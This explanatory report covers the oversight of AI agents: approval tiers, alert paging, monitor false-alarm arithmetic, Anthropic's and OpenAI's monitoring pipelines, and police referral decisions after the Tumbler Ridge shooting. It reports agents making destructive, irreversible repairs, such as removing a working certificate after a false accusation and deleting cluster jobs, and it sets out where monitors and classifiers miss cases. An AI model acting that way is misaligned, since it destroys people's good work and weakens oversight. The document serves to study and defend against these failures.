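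The result is suggestive at most, and Kadu and colleagues themselves treat the comparison as descriptive. They used one fixed version of the task for each timing, so the repeated runs are not independent tests. The available repairs also differed between the two timings, and the agent failed partly because it broke a rule about how to make them. The agent failed in the same way after commitment in a hotel-booking version, but they did not run that version with the earlier timing.

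An agent that has just found its own mistake may choose the most direct repair available, even a destructive one, and organisations can plan for this. Once the agent's work has been committed, it would be safer to let the agent report the error and propose a repair, but not delete anything.

### Acting on a wrong flag

Undoing an agent's work can destroy good work if the flag is wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents damage correct work after a false accusation. It used 365 tasks in six domains and scored only runs in which the work was correct before the accusation. A message, a file or another part of the agent's surroundings then blamed that work for a later problem without naming a fix. The agent could find evidence supporting its work, but it could not reach the systems holding the facts that would settle the matter. The right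 response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's approved security certificate for a mismatch. No replacement existed, so removing the certificate would switch off the site's encrypted connections. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged these constraints but still removed it. To measure the damage, the researchers replayed 60 connection attempts, all of which succeeded with the certificate in place and failed without it.

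Across 14 models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the share of runs in which a false accusation led to damage ranged from 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.06% (MiniMax-M2.7). The rate was 19.66% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol. Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and then made the damaging change. Stronger models did damage less often, but when they did, they had often already cited the evidence that their work was right. Agents were more likely to override that evidence when they had finished the work in the same session than when they had inherited it with saved records.

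The researchers then tried three safeguards on GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, each running in four different agent programs:

| Safeguard | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| None | 41.89% |
| A written rule that the agent needs new, checkable evidence before it reverses verified work | 13.15% |
| A gate that blocks destructive commands until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms again | 11.91% |
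| The same gate, switched on only when the transcript suggests that the agent is wrongly accepting blame or ignoring evidence | 10.82% |

These accusations were all false by design, so the study does not show how often the safeguards would delay a justified repair. They were also not classifier flags, but an organisation that sends a flag straight back to the agent with an instruction to fix the problem creates much the same situation. If 90 of every 100 flags were wrong and the agent reacted as these two models did, it would damage about 38 pieces of good work to repair at most ten bad ones. With the best of the three safeguards, it would still damage about ten good ones.

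Staff should answer an unconfirmed flag only with steps that are easy to reverse, such as a pause. They should not restore old data, cancel an order or delete a file until someone has compared the flag with the evidence. Before restoring anything, they should also save the current state so that they can reverse the rollback if the flag turns out to be false.

### Checking before the irreversible step

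C's meter readings can't be recovered once the agent clears the meter, so a useful check has to come before then. Partnership on AI argues more generally that the amount of real-time checking an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, how reversible they are, and its affordances, meaning what its design lets it do. An agent that chooses its own tools and keeps a memory across sessions can fail in less obvious ways than one that follows a fixed procedure. Since no single control catches everything, Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps.

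Its list of irreversible actions includes deleting data, yet Lemkin recovered the deleted database. The list is best read as a cautious default that an organisation may relax for a particular system after testing a restore on it.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* turns the principle into three tiers:

- **Autonomous:** the action is low-risk and reversible, and the agent carries it out alone.
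- **Notify:** the action carries medium risk, and the agent goes ahead while an operator is kept aware of it.
- **Approve:** the action is high-risk or irreversible, and the agent waits for a person's explicit approval.

AWS advises enforcing the tiers at the gateway between the agent and other systems, where software can stop a call before it runs. A written policy alone would depend on the agent following it. The reviewer should see the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history of what the agent has done so far. In C's case, the likely impact and the history would have helped most, because the history contained the words "I may move out".

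Under these tiers, the agent could close C's account on its own if the supplier keeps earlier versions of the record and no other process acts on the closure immediately. The charge might fall under "notify", since the supplier can refund it. Before clearing the meter, the agent needs either to get approval or to copy the readings. The email is harder to place. Nobody can unsend it, but most move-out emails are correct and a mistake is usually easy to explain, so an automatic check that C had given notice might be enough.

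An approval can also go out of date before the agent uses it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a $4,800 claim, but before payment a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, so the approval no longer covers it. The paper's proposed controller stores the facts behind each approval, cancels the permission to proceed if one of them changes, and checks again immediately before the action. An engineer, not the agent, registers each type of action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. Given the same doubt, the controller might only monitor a reversible action but send an irreversible one to a reviewer.

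In a scripted replay of 42 cases, the controller identified 15 approvals that had become invalid. It held 14 of the actions and compensated for the other, which had already taken effect. Two of the authors appear to work for a vendor of such software, and the comparison system never rechecked an approval. The replay therefore shows how the method works, but it doesn't show that the method beats a simple check at the moment of payment, which would also have caught the $7,200 estimate.

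Telling an agent to check again may do little. In the main clinic experiment by Kadu and colleagues, a session's location changed after Claude Opus 5 had first seen it. The agent completed the booking correctly in none of 16 cases without help, in 2 of 16 when the confirmation page included a reminder and a link to the current record, and in 15 of 16 when the page showed the new location. Approval pages should also show the current facts, which would probably help human reviewers too.

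### What the checks cost

Requiring approval for every action that an organisation cannot fully reverse can take a lot of staff time. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and each review takes two minutes. If 5% of the actions need approval, the reviews take almost 17 hours a day, or about two people working eight hours each. If the company also requires approval for every email, and this raises the share to 40%, the reviews take 133 hours a day, or about 17 people. Reviewers under that pressure may start approving requests without reading them, and the check would then catch little.

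Software can do part of this work. AWS recommends an automatic filter that rejects clear policy violations first, so that people see mainly the ambiguous cases. But Partnership on AI says that automatic monitoring can add costs comparable to those of running the agents, and that a badly calibrated monitor can overwhelm people or miss critical failures.

A timed hold takes less staff time for actions that can wait, because it needs a reviewer only if something raises a flag. It protects only against mistakes that the monitor catches before the hold ends. The facts can also change during a long hold or a slow approval, so the system has to check them again before it acts.

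Keeping everything restorable takes up storage, and the old versions and backups also preserve personal data that a customer may ask the company to erase. Ding and colleagues point out that erasing data from a record that nobody is allowed to alter would break that rule. The supplier could keep earlier versions of C's record for a limited period, but it could not use them to restore the record if a flag arrived after that period ended.

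An agent can stall indefinitely if its reviewer is unavailable, so AWS advises setting a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. For clearing a meter, the safe default is to do nothing. For a message warning a household of a gas leak, waiting could be far worse than a false alarm, so the supplier should let the agent send it at once and notify an operator, even though nobody can take it back.

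## Deciding which flags reach a person, and how fast

In the case of the misdirected bills, the energy supplier's software paged an employee at minute 40, and the employee confirmed the error 15 minutes later. If the same flag had gone into a queue at 17:00 on a Friday, it might have gone unread until 09:00 on Monday, 64 hours later. But the supplier can't page someone for every flag. Serious errors are rare, so most flags are false alarms, and people who get too many of them stop reading carefully. Most of the practice comes from software operations teams, who faced the same problem with failing servers long before companies used AI agents.

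### Pages, queues and logs

A flag can become a page, a ticket or a log entry. Someone must respond to a page within minutes, at night if necessary. A ticket waits in a queue until someone takes it, usually in working hours. A log entry interrupts nobody and is there for an investigator to look up later. *Google SRE Book*, a reader's notes on the handbook of Google's operations engineers, gives the usual rule, which is to page when an engineer has to act immediately, open a ticket when the action can wait, and log whatever may help to find a cause later.

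According to the same notes, software should do all the interpreting and contact people only when they need to act. That works for a full disk, because usage crosses a set limit and somebody has to free some space. It works less well for an AI monitor, because its flag is a judgement that may be wrong. Somebody often has to read the transcript to find out whether any action is needed, so an organisation that pages people about these flags has to accept that some of the pages will be unnecessary.

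A queue without an owner and a response time does little more than record flags. According to Google's *Dealing with Interrupts*, some teams assign tickets to members at random, others expect people to pick them up as they can, and some manage the work by an expected response time. A queue also fails if flags arrive faster than people can judge them. If 100 flags arrive each working day and staff can handle 80, then after 20 working days 400 are waiting and a new flag waits five days for its turn.

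Anthropic reported that by spring 2026, faults in its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. A person had to judge each flagged environment. In April the company stopped all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. But few businesses could stop answering customers for a month to clear a queue of flagged outputs.

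### How an on-call team works

Paging systems usually combine four things:

1. **Severity levels.** Each flag gets a level, which determines where it goes and how fast someone must respond.
2. **A rota.** At any hour, one named person is on call, and often a second person is the backup.
3. **An acknowledgement deadline.** The person on call has to confirm within a few minutes that they have seen the page.
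4. **Automatic escalation.** If nobody confirms in time, the software pages the backup, and then perhaps a manager.

The energy supplier might use these levels:

| Level | Example | Where the flag goes | Response within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent may still be emailing customers' files to the wrong people | Page; software also suspends the agent's email | 5 minutes |
| 2 | A landlord has received a false move-out notice, but the agent has finished its task | Page | 30 minutes |
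| 3 | The agent has set a wrong monthly payment, due in two weeks | Queue | One working day |
| 4 | The agent's reply was clumsy but correct | Log | No deadline |

Great Circle's *How often should your engineers be on call* (2018) gives the two paging times, five and 30 minutes, as Google's standard ones, measured from the page until the engineer is logged in and working on the problem. An engineer with 30 minutes to respond can go out to dinner or the cinema with a laptop, but one with five minutes can hardly leave home. A team should therefore promise the shorter time only for flags where responding 25 minutes sooner makes a difference.

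The acknowledgement deadline has to leave the backup enough time to respond. If a flag needs a response within 30 minutes and the first person has ten minutes to acknowledge the page, the backup has 20 minutes left when the second page arrives. If the flag needs a response within five minutes, there is almost no time for escalation, so the software may have to page both people at once. Someone may also acknowledge a page and then fall asleep again, in which case the backup won't be paged unless the software starts a second timer that runs until somebody records a decision.

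The number of real incidents limits how much one person can cover. Google's *Being On-Call* reports that an incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause, repairing the damage and writing a review. Google therefore allows at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift, and a typical shift should have none. Operations engineers should also spend at least half their time on project work, according to Google's *On-Call*, because otherwise nobody fixes the faults that cause the pages. For the misdirected bills, confirming the flag took 15 minutes, but someone still had to find out why the agent's file search picked the wrong customer.

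Google counts alerts with the same root cause as one incident. AI monitors should group flags the same way. If a faulty file search causes an agent to send 40 customers the wrong bills, the monitor should send one alert that lists all 40 cases and add later cases to it.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings as they become more frequent and less often important. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* describes how employees who are paged too often skim or ignore pages, and sometimes miss a real one.

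Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measured how often people refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve it. Claude Code can ask users for approval before it runs a command, and they approve 97% of these requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one harmless request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

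The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the quickest to click. They also reviewed requests before an action, rather than afterwards as with a late flag. These differences probably don't fully explain the low overall figure, which is the best available warning about what happens when people review a long run of mostly harmless items.

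People look harder at requests that come less often and contain more to judge. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a safety concern, but they show that users read the plans.

### The false-alarm arithmetic

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. The share of its flags that are true depends on three numbers:

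share of flags that are true = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of runs that contain a serious case, r is the monitor's recall (the share of serious cases it flags), and f is its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless runs it flags). A run is one task an agent carries out from start to finish.

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 runs a week, of which 10 are serious. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so it raises 9 true flags and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is true. If every flag paged someone, a page would arrive about every ten minutes, day and night. At ten minutes each, the 1,009 flags would take about 168 hours to review, so the company would need more than four people working 40-hour weeks and doing nothing else.

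The reviewers' workload depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. Cutting that rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would leave only 109 flags and 18 hours of review. Catching all ten cases without reducing false alarms would still mean 1,010 flags.

A second filter that examines each flag more thoroughly is often the easiest way to reduce the review workload. Suppose it keeps 95% of the true flags and removes 98% of the false ones. On average, 8.55 true flags and 20 false ones remain, about 29 in all, and three in ten are true. Reviewing them takes less than five hours. But the company now misses 1.45 serious cases a week instead of one.

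That loss may be smaller than it looks, because tired reviewers miss cases too. If reviewers facing 1,009 flags wrongly dismissed half of the true ones, they would find 4.5 serious cases. If they recognised 90% of the true flags in the short list, they would find 7.7. These two rates are assumptions, but reviewers would find more serious cases with the filter even if it raised the share of true flags they recognised only from 90% to 95%.

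Google's limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift allows 28 a week, about the same as the 29 flags on the short list. The list would take somewhat less work than this comparison suggests, because a real incident takes six hours but a false alarm takes only ten minutes to dismiss. Real incidents would take about 51 hours a week and false alarms a little over three. A team could manage that, but 29 pages a week would be far more than the single-digit number, or slightly more, that Great Circle describes as typical at Google. Many of the 29 flags should therefore go to a queue instead of paging someone.

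### Anthropic's review funnel

In February 2026 Anthropic described how it monitored its employees' use of Claude Code. For more than 90% of employees, a language model checked at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm, and a third step summarised what was left. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

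At ten minutes each, 10,000 flags a week would take 1,667 hours, or about 42 full-time reviewers. Reading 20 transcripts takes a little over three hours. This reduction is far steeper than in the worked example, and how well it works depends on the filter and the summaries. Anthropic had tested the first model but not the filter. The first model flagged 91% of 187 artificial transcripts of subtle attacks and did better on three smaller sets.

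Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, described a larger system with two monitors. The one that reads only the agent's output covers more traffic, and the one that also reads the prompts covers less:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from the most common agent frameworks | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
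| Exchanges with consequential tool calls from the most common frameworks | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other programming-interface traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| An additional sample of all traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02% |

The second monitor also reads everything the first one flags. Because later exchanges in a long session include the earlier ones, a 25% sample covers more than 25% of the work. In August, with similar sampling rates, roughly half of all text from agent frameworks passed through the second monitor at some point, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

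By April, researchers were reading about 50 transcripts a week by hand, up from 20 in February. The commentary gives the same figure for August. The monitors flagged 1% to 1.2% of the internal traffic they checked, roughly ten times the 0.1% false-alarm rate in the worked example. At 1%, a million harmless runs would produce 10,000 flags. The units differ, because Anthropic's monitors check parts of a session rather than whole runs, but a company that planned its staffing around 0.1% could have far too few reviewers.

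Anthropic also tested the second stage for the monitor that reads prompts. This stage removes 95% of the flags it receives. When staff mixed five transcripts from an internal attack exercise into a day's traffic, it passed four of them on. With only five cases, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

In two real incidents, the model Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. The first stage flagged both, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline, probably because the second stage concentrates on signs of the most dangerous behaviour. A filter built to find sabotage can easily discard an ordinary accident, and most organisations have far more accidents than sabotage. They could send flags for accidents to whoever runs the affected system, in this case the cluster's operators, without giving researchers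 more flags to review.

Monitoring a sample of outputs makes more sense for learning about a model than for protecting the people its output affects. The commentary *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) sets out Anthropic's argument in four steps: a model that takes harmful actions will probably do so repeatedly, some of those actions will fall in monitored traffic, the monitors will probably detect at least one, and staff can then limit the harm. In April Anthropic supported the first step by calculating that if a model misbehaves independently at each of many opportunities, the chance that it does so exactly once is at most about 37%. The argument covers harm that the company can recover from, but it offers little to customer B, whose bank details went out in a single email.

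### What is public about OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents and reviews their sessions within 30 minutes of the end, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. If a flag then paged someone who responded in five minutes, a person could be reading the transcript 35 minutes after the session ended. If flags instead went into a queue that staff read once a day, the monitor's speed would gain the company very little.

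GovAI notes that OpenAI's monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently reported. Employees may notice only the obvious cases, so this doesn't show that the monitor catches every incident. If employees reported 5 out of 50 incidents, the monitor could flag all 5 and still miss most of the other 45. As far as GovAI knows, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that have published anything about their offline monitoring.

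GovAI asks companies to report what share of artificial attacks reach human review, and what share of those the reviewers escalate. The second number would have been useful at Anthropic, where reviewers dismissed correct flags on training environments as false alarms. Recall figures for the first monitor don't account for correct flags that reviewers later dismiss.

### Choosing when to page

A low paging threshold brings more real cases to a person quickly, but it also wakes people for more false alarms. If the threshold is higher, more real cases have to wait, though they will still be seen as long as flags below the threshold go to a queue that somebody reads.

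Suppose the company with 29 filtered flags a week pages someone only for the ten its monitor rates most likely to be true, and five of those are true. Paging for all 29 would bring another 3.55 true flags to someone immediately, but would also add about 15 false pages, or roughly four for each extra true flag. Those interruptions are worthwhile only if a night's delay would let the harm grow.

The choice can be written as a rule. Page when

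P × L > C

where P is the probability that the flag is true, L is the loss that an immediate response would prevent compared with a response the next morning, and C is the cost of the page. If a page costs €200 in pay and lost sleep, an unfiltered flag, with a P of 0.9%, justifies one only if the immediate response would save more than about €22,000. For a filtered flag, with a P of 30%, about €670 is enough. The true cost of a page rises with the number of pages, because each one makes the next a little easier to ignore.

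L differs from the severity of the harm. Waking an engineer would not have restored C's meter readings, so the cleared meter would justify paging someone only if the agent might be about to clear others. The false email to C's landlord did less permanent damage but was more urgent. An organisation that set severity levels by harm alone would misjudge the urgency of both cases.

### Stopping the agent before anyone looks

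Software can stop an agent before a person can respond. Whether it should do so on an unconfirmed flag depends mostly on how much harm a mistaken stop would do.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which a mistaken block causes little disruption. In auto mode, a classifier checks risky actions before they run, instead of the user. When it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and alerts the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

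The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff. If every wrong block ended the session, and the errors were independent, an agent that took 500 such actions would have a 13% chance of finishing (0.996^500). Under the actual rule, it would be wrongly blocked about twice and would usually find another approach. It would rarely reach the limit of three blocks in a row by chance, but it could if it needed one particular action that the classifier kept misjudging.

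In the test with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The tired testers caught only six that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users had chosen their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic sells the product, so it has a reason to favour these results, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice fits the experiment if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

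Stopping an agent after a late flag can prevent only what it would do next. In the worked example, pausing an agent after each of the 1,009 unfiltered flags would mean about 1,000 wrong pauses a week. If each lasted an hour, the company would lose about 1,000 hours of agent time. It would lose only about 20 hours if it paused agents only for flags that remained after the second filter.

A narrow stop disrupts less work. In the case of the misdirected bills, the supplier suspended only the agent's email, and the agent could have continued with other work. An automatic stop can also allow a flag to be handled with a ticket instead of a page, if nothing the agent has already delivered is still doing harm. The supplier still had to wake someone about the bills because A had the attachment and could forward it at any moment.

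### A model as first reviewer

In practice, the second filter in the worked example would usually be another language model. Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions the first flagged before deciding whether to block them. On the 10,000 real actions, the second stage reduced wrong blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

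The second stage thus removed about 95% of the false alarms and kept about 89% of the true ones. The table applies these figures, and those from Anthropic's test with five planted transcripts, to the 1,009 weekly flags. The results are rough because neither test used cases like those in the worked example.

| Second filter | True flags left | False flags left | Share true | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
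| None | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 |
| As assumed above | 8.55 | 20 | 30% | 5 |
| At the rates of auto mode | 8.0 | 47 | 15% | 9 |
| At the rates of the five-transcript test | 7.2 | 50 | 13% | 10 |

Even the weakest of these filters cuts the review work from more than four full-time jobs to about ten hours a week. It also discards nearly two in every nine real cases, so a model should be the first reviewer only where the organisation can tolerate missing those cases or has another way to find them.

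In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted something the user had written as permission when it did not cover the action. A request to tidy up a proposed code change, for instance, is not permission to overwrite the project's history. The supplier's agent made a similar mistake when it took C's "I may move out" as notice, and a model reviewing the transcript could easily repeat it. Instructions can help. Auto mode's classifier, for example, treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. It also is not given the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken justification cannot influence its verdict.

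A model's summaries for human reviewers can pass its errors on to them. If the summary of C's case began "customer gave notice", a reviewer with 50 summaries to read might never open the transcript. For actions that depend on permission, the summary should include the user's exact words.

An organisation also needs to know how many real cases its filter discards. Reading a random sample of the discarded flags is unlikely to show this. In the worked example, the filter discards about 980 false flags a week and, on average, 0.45 true ones, so someone who reads 50 of them has about a 2% chance of finding a true one. Planting known cases works much better. If staff plant 100 and the filter passes on 95, it probably catches between 89% and 98% of cases of that kind. The planted cases should include ordinary mistakes, such as a file sent to the wrong customer or a batch of deleted jobs, as well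 as deliberate attacks. Staff also have to mark the planted cases in the records, so that nobody pages a colleague about an incident that never happened.

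## Flagged conversations and the decision to tell the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user had been describing scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees read the conversations. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

In this case the monitoring worked, and the flag reached people who could act on it. The flag concerned what a user had written, so there was no agent action to roll back. The company had to decide whether to make a referral, a report it sends to the police on its own initiative. A company's referral threshold is how much danger, and how much evidence of it, the company requires before making one.

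### Tumbler Ridge

The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, wrote the messages over several days. According to the Wall Street Journal's reporting, as retold by Financial Express, some employees saw a possible real-world threat and wanted to inform the Canadian authorities, while others doubted that the case met the legal and internal standards. Leadership decided against a referral. A spokeswoman later said that a referral would have required "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

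The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy said the company has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company found a second account only after the shooter's name became public (O’Leary, 2026).

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed their mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and died there by suicide. At least 25 people were injured, though *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) gives the number as 27. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. Before the shooting, officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed firearms.

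In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the failure to notify police, and the province's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient". CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) reported that several victims' families announced lawsuits that month. On 21 September British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco, alleging negligence, a defective product, and aiding and abetting a mass shooting. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy".

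The province also alleges that the reviewers judged the shooter a credible risk and recommended a referral, and that ChatGPT reinforced the shooter's violent thinking. OpenAI had not responded to the complaint when Tom's Hardware reported on it in *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

It is still unclear how strongly the staff urged a referral. The mother of an injured girl said that 12 employees had advocated one, but the Journal reported that a dozen employees read the messages and only some of them wanted to call the police. Leadership overruled a unanimous review if all twelve agreed, whereas a split would mean that the case was hard to judge even for people who had read everything. The conversations would help to settle this, but OpenAI has given them only to the RCMP and has refused the province's request to see them.

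### How OpenAI's threshold has changed

In 2025 OpenAI's stated policy let reviewers report a user who posed an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. O'Leary wrote in her letter of 26 February 2026 that in June 2025 the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". It had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user about to commit violence may never discuss the target, means and timing with a chatbot. She wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had banned.

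OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, sets out the current process:

1. Automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag an account or conversation.
2. A trained reviewer reads it in context, along with any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case.
3. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation, which rates the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
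4. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

OpenAI's new threshold still uses the words "imminent" and "credible", but the company has changed what evidence it accepts as meeting that threshold. Outsiders can't tell from the wording how much lower the new threshold is, and O'Leary's statement about the banned account is the most concrete information available.

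O'Leary wrote her letter 16 days after the shooting and dated the work on the criteria to "several months" earlier. OpenAI had therefore apparently begun loosening its rules before the shooting, without applying the new ones to an account it had banned under the old ones. A company that lowers its threshold for telling the police should review the recent borderline cases it decided not to report. There are far fewer of these than new flags, and reviewers have already identified them as worrying.

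Anthropic's published standard is broader because it does not require the harm to be imminent. Its privacy policy allows it to disclose user data when it believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. The policy permits disclosure but does not require it, and Anthropic has not published the criteria its reviewers use to decide when to disclose.

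### The referrals of 2026

Four cases show how differently referrals can turn out. The details come from Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Narc’d To The FBI* (2026), Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* and IBTimes UK's *'If I Can't Have Her, Nobody Can'*, which draw on police statements, court records and local reporting.

| Place and company | What the user wrote | Known delay | What followed |
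|---|---|---|---|
| South Palm Beach, Florida; OpenAI | In March, that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month | The FBI gave the records to the sheriff in May | Arrest, guilty plea and eight years' probation |
| San Francisco; Anthropic | On 14 August, that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights" | Anthropic told police after four days | A ban; no arrest or charge by 4 September |
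| Lee County, Florida; Anthropic | On 26 September, allegedly, that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and a day later something about a new gun | The felony charge came four days after the first message | The charge was still pending in October |
| Namyangju, South Korea; Anthropic | On 24 November, that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters | Police searched his home after eight days | No explosives; police are considering whether he can be charged |

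Neither company has said how long its reviewers took in any of these cases. In Lee County, the flag, the review, the report, the police identification of the woman and the charge all happened within four days, so the reviewer must have acted quickly. In San Francisco, Anthropic alone took four days. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) summarises reports that Anthropic contacted the FBI immediately in the Korean case. If so, the agencies spent nearly all of the eight days passing the case between them and tracing the man's internet address.

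The delay was most dangerous in South Palm Beach. Darren Zhou, 25, had given himself until the end of March, but the sheriff's office received his messages only in May. The date of OpenAI's report is not public, so the delay may have occurred at the company, the FBI or both. If he had kept to his deadline, the referral would have arrived weeks too late. A threshold of imminent danger makes sense only if reports can reach a local officer within hours. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI promised the Canadian government direct points of contact with Canadian police.

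Even so, Zhou's case is the best public evidence that referrals can help. He had described waiting for the woman in the car park of her gym with flowers and killing her if she rejected him. A deputy who read the messages saw "rehearsal and planning" in them. When deputies checked on the woman, she showed them threatening and sexual messages he had sent from app-generated numbers after she blocked him. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and illegal use of a phone. The judge withheld a formal conviction and ordered two years of electronic monitoring, treatment and no contact with her. His lawyer said he was not violent and had never owned the guns he wrote about.

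In the other three cases, nobody has shown that the user meant what they said. The San Francisco man told a newspaper that he was not serious. The woman in Lee County said she had used Claude as a diary, and she reportedly denied any real intention to attack, according to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*. The Korean man said he had been swearing at the AI as a joke because he disliked its answers.

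It is also unclear whether such messages are crimes. Florida's law covers a threat sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". The woman in Lee County apparently thought she was writing to nobody, but a reviewer at Anthropic read her messages. South Korean police face a similar question about a threat made to a chatbot.

### Why a company should report sooner

A company sees only the conversation, while the police may have other information about the user. OpenAI's reviewers had descriptions of gun violence from someone they knew little about, and the RCMP had a record of mental health visits and of guns once removed from the home. Each set of facts may have looked inconclusive alone, but together they would have been much more alarming. Under a high threshold for reporting, the company has to establish the danger by itself, and it usually can't, because it does not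 know whether the user owns a gun or has threatened somebody before. In Zhou's case, the former girlfriend had the corroborating messages, and the deputies found them only because OpenAI had reported him.

A ban, by contrast, doesn't alert the person at risk or anyone who could intervene. OpenAI describes most bans for violence as a matter between itself and the user. The user can also open another account, and the company loses track of them if it doesn't recognise the new account, as happened with Van Rootselaar.

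Hoodline (2026) describes another lawsuit against OpenAI, brought by a plaintiff known as Doe. Doe alleges that the company deactivated a user's account in August 2025, but that human reviewers restored it and did not notify potential targets. Doe also says that OpenAI acknowledged a formal notice of abuse sent in November but did not follow up. OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing and had suspended the relevant accounts.

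British Columbia also disputes that privacy prevented OpenAI from calling the police. OpenAI already had the shooter's name, email address and approximate location, and its privacy policy for users outside the EU and the US allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. The bereaved families see a short phone call as a small burden compared with eight deaths.

It is harder to establish whether that call would have saved anyone. The police had visited the home before and had taken guns away, and the shooting still happened. A referral in June 2025 would have given them a reason to return, but what they would have found eight months before the attack is unknown. Those who favour a lower threshold need only show that a referral had a modest chance of preventing eight deaths, and that OpenAI could have picked out this account without also reporting a great many harmless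 people.

### Why a company should report less

Far more people write about violence than commit it, so a lower threshold for telling the police mostly means reporting more harmless people, for the same reason that most monitor flags are false. Some are writing fiction, and others are angry or describing thoughts that frighten them. OpenAI gave the distress of unnecessary police contact as one of its reasons for caution. In the Korean case, officers came to the man's home to search for explosives, with a special forces unit on standby, because of something he had typed eight days earlier.

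A police referral can have more severe consequences than a search. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet and banned from approaching the boy. His lawyer denies guilt. The referral may have saved the boy's life, or the man may have been detained over chatbot messages that did not reflect a real plan.

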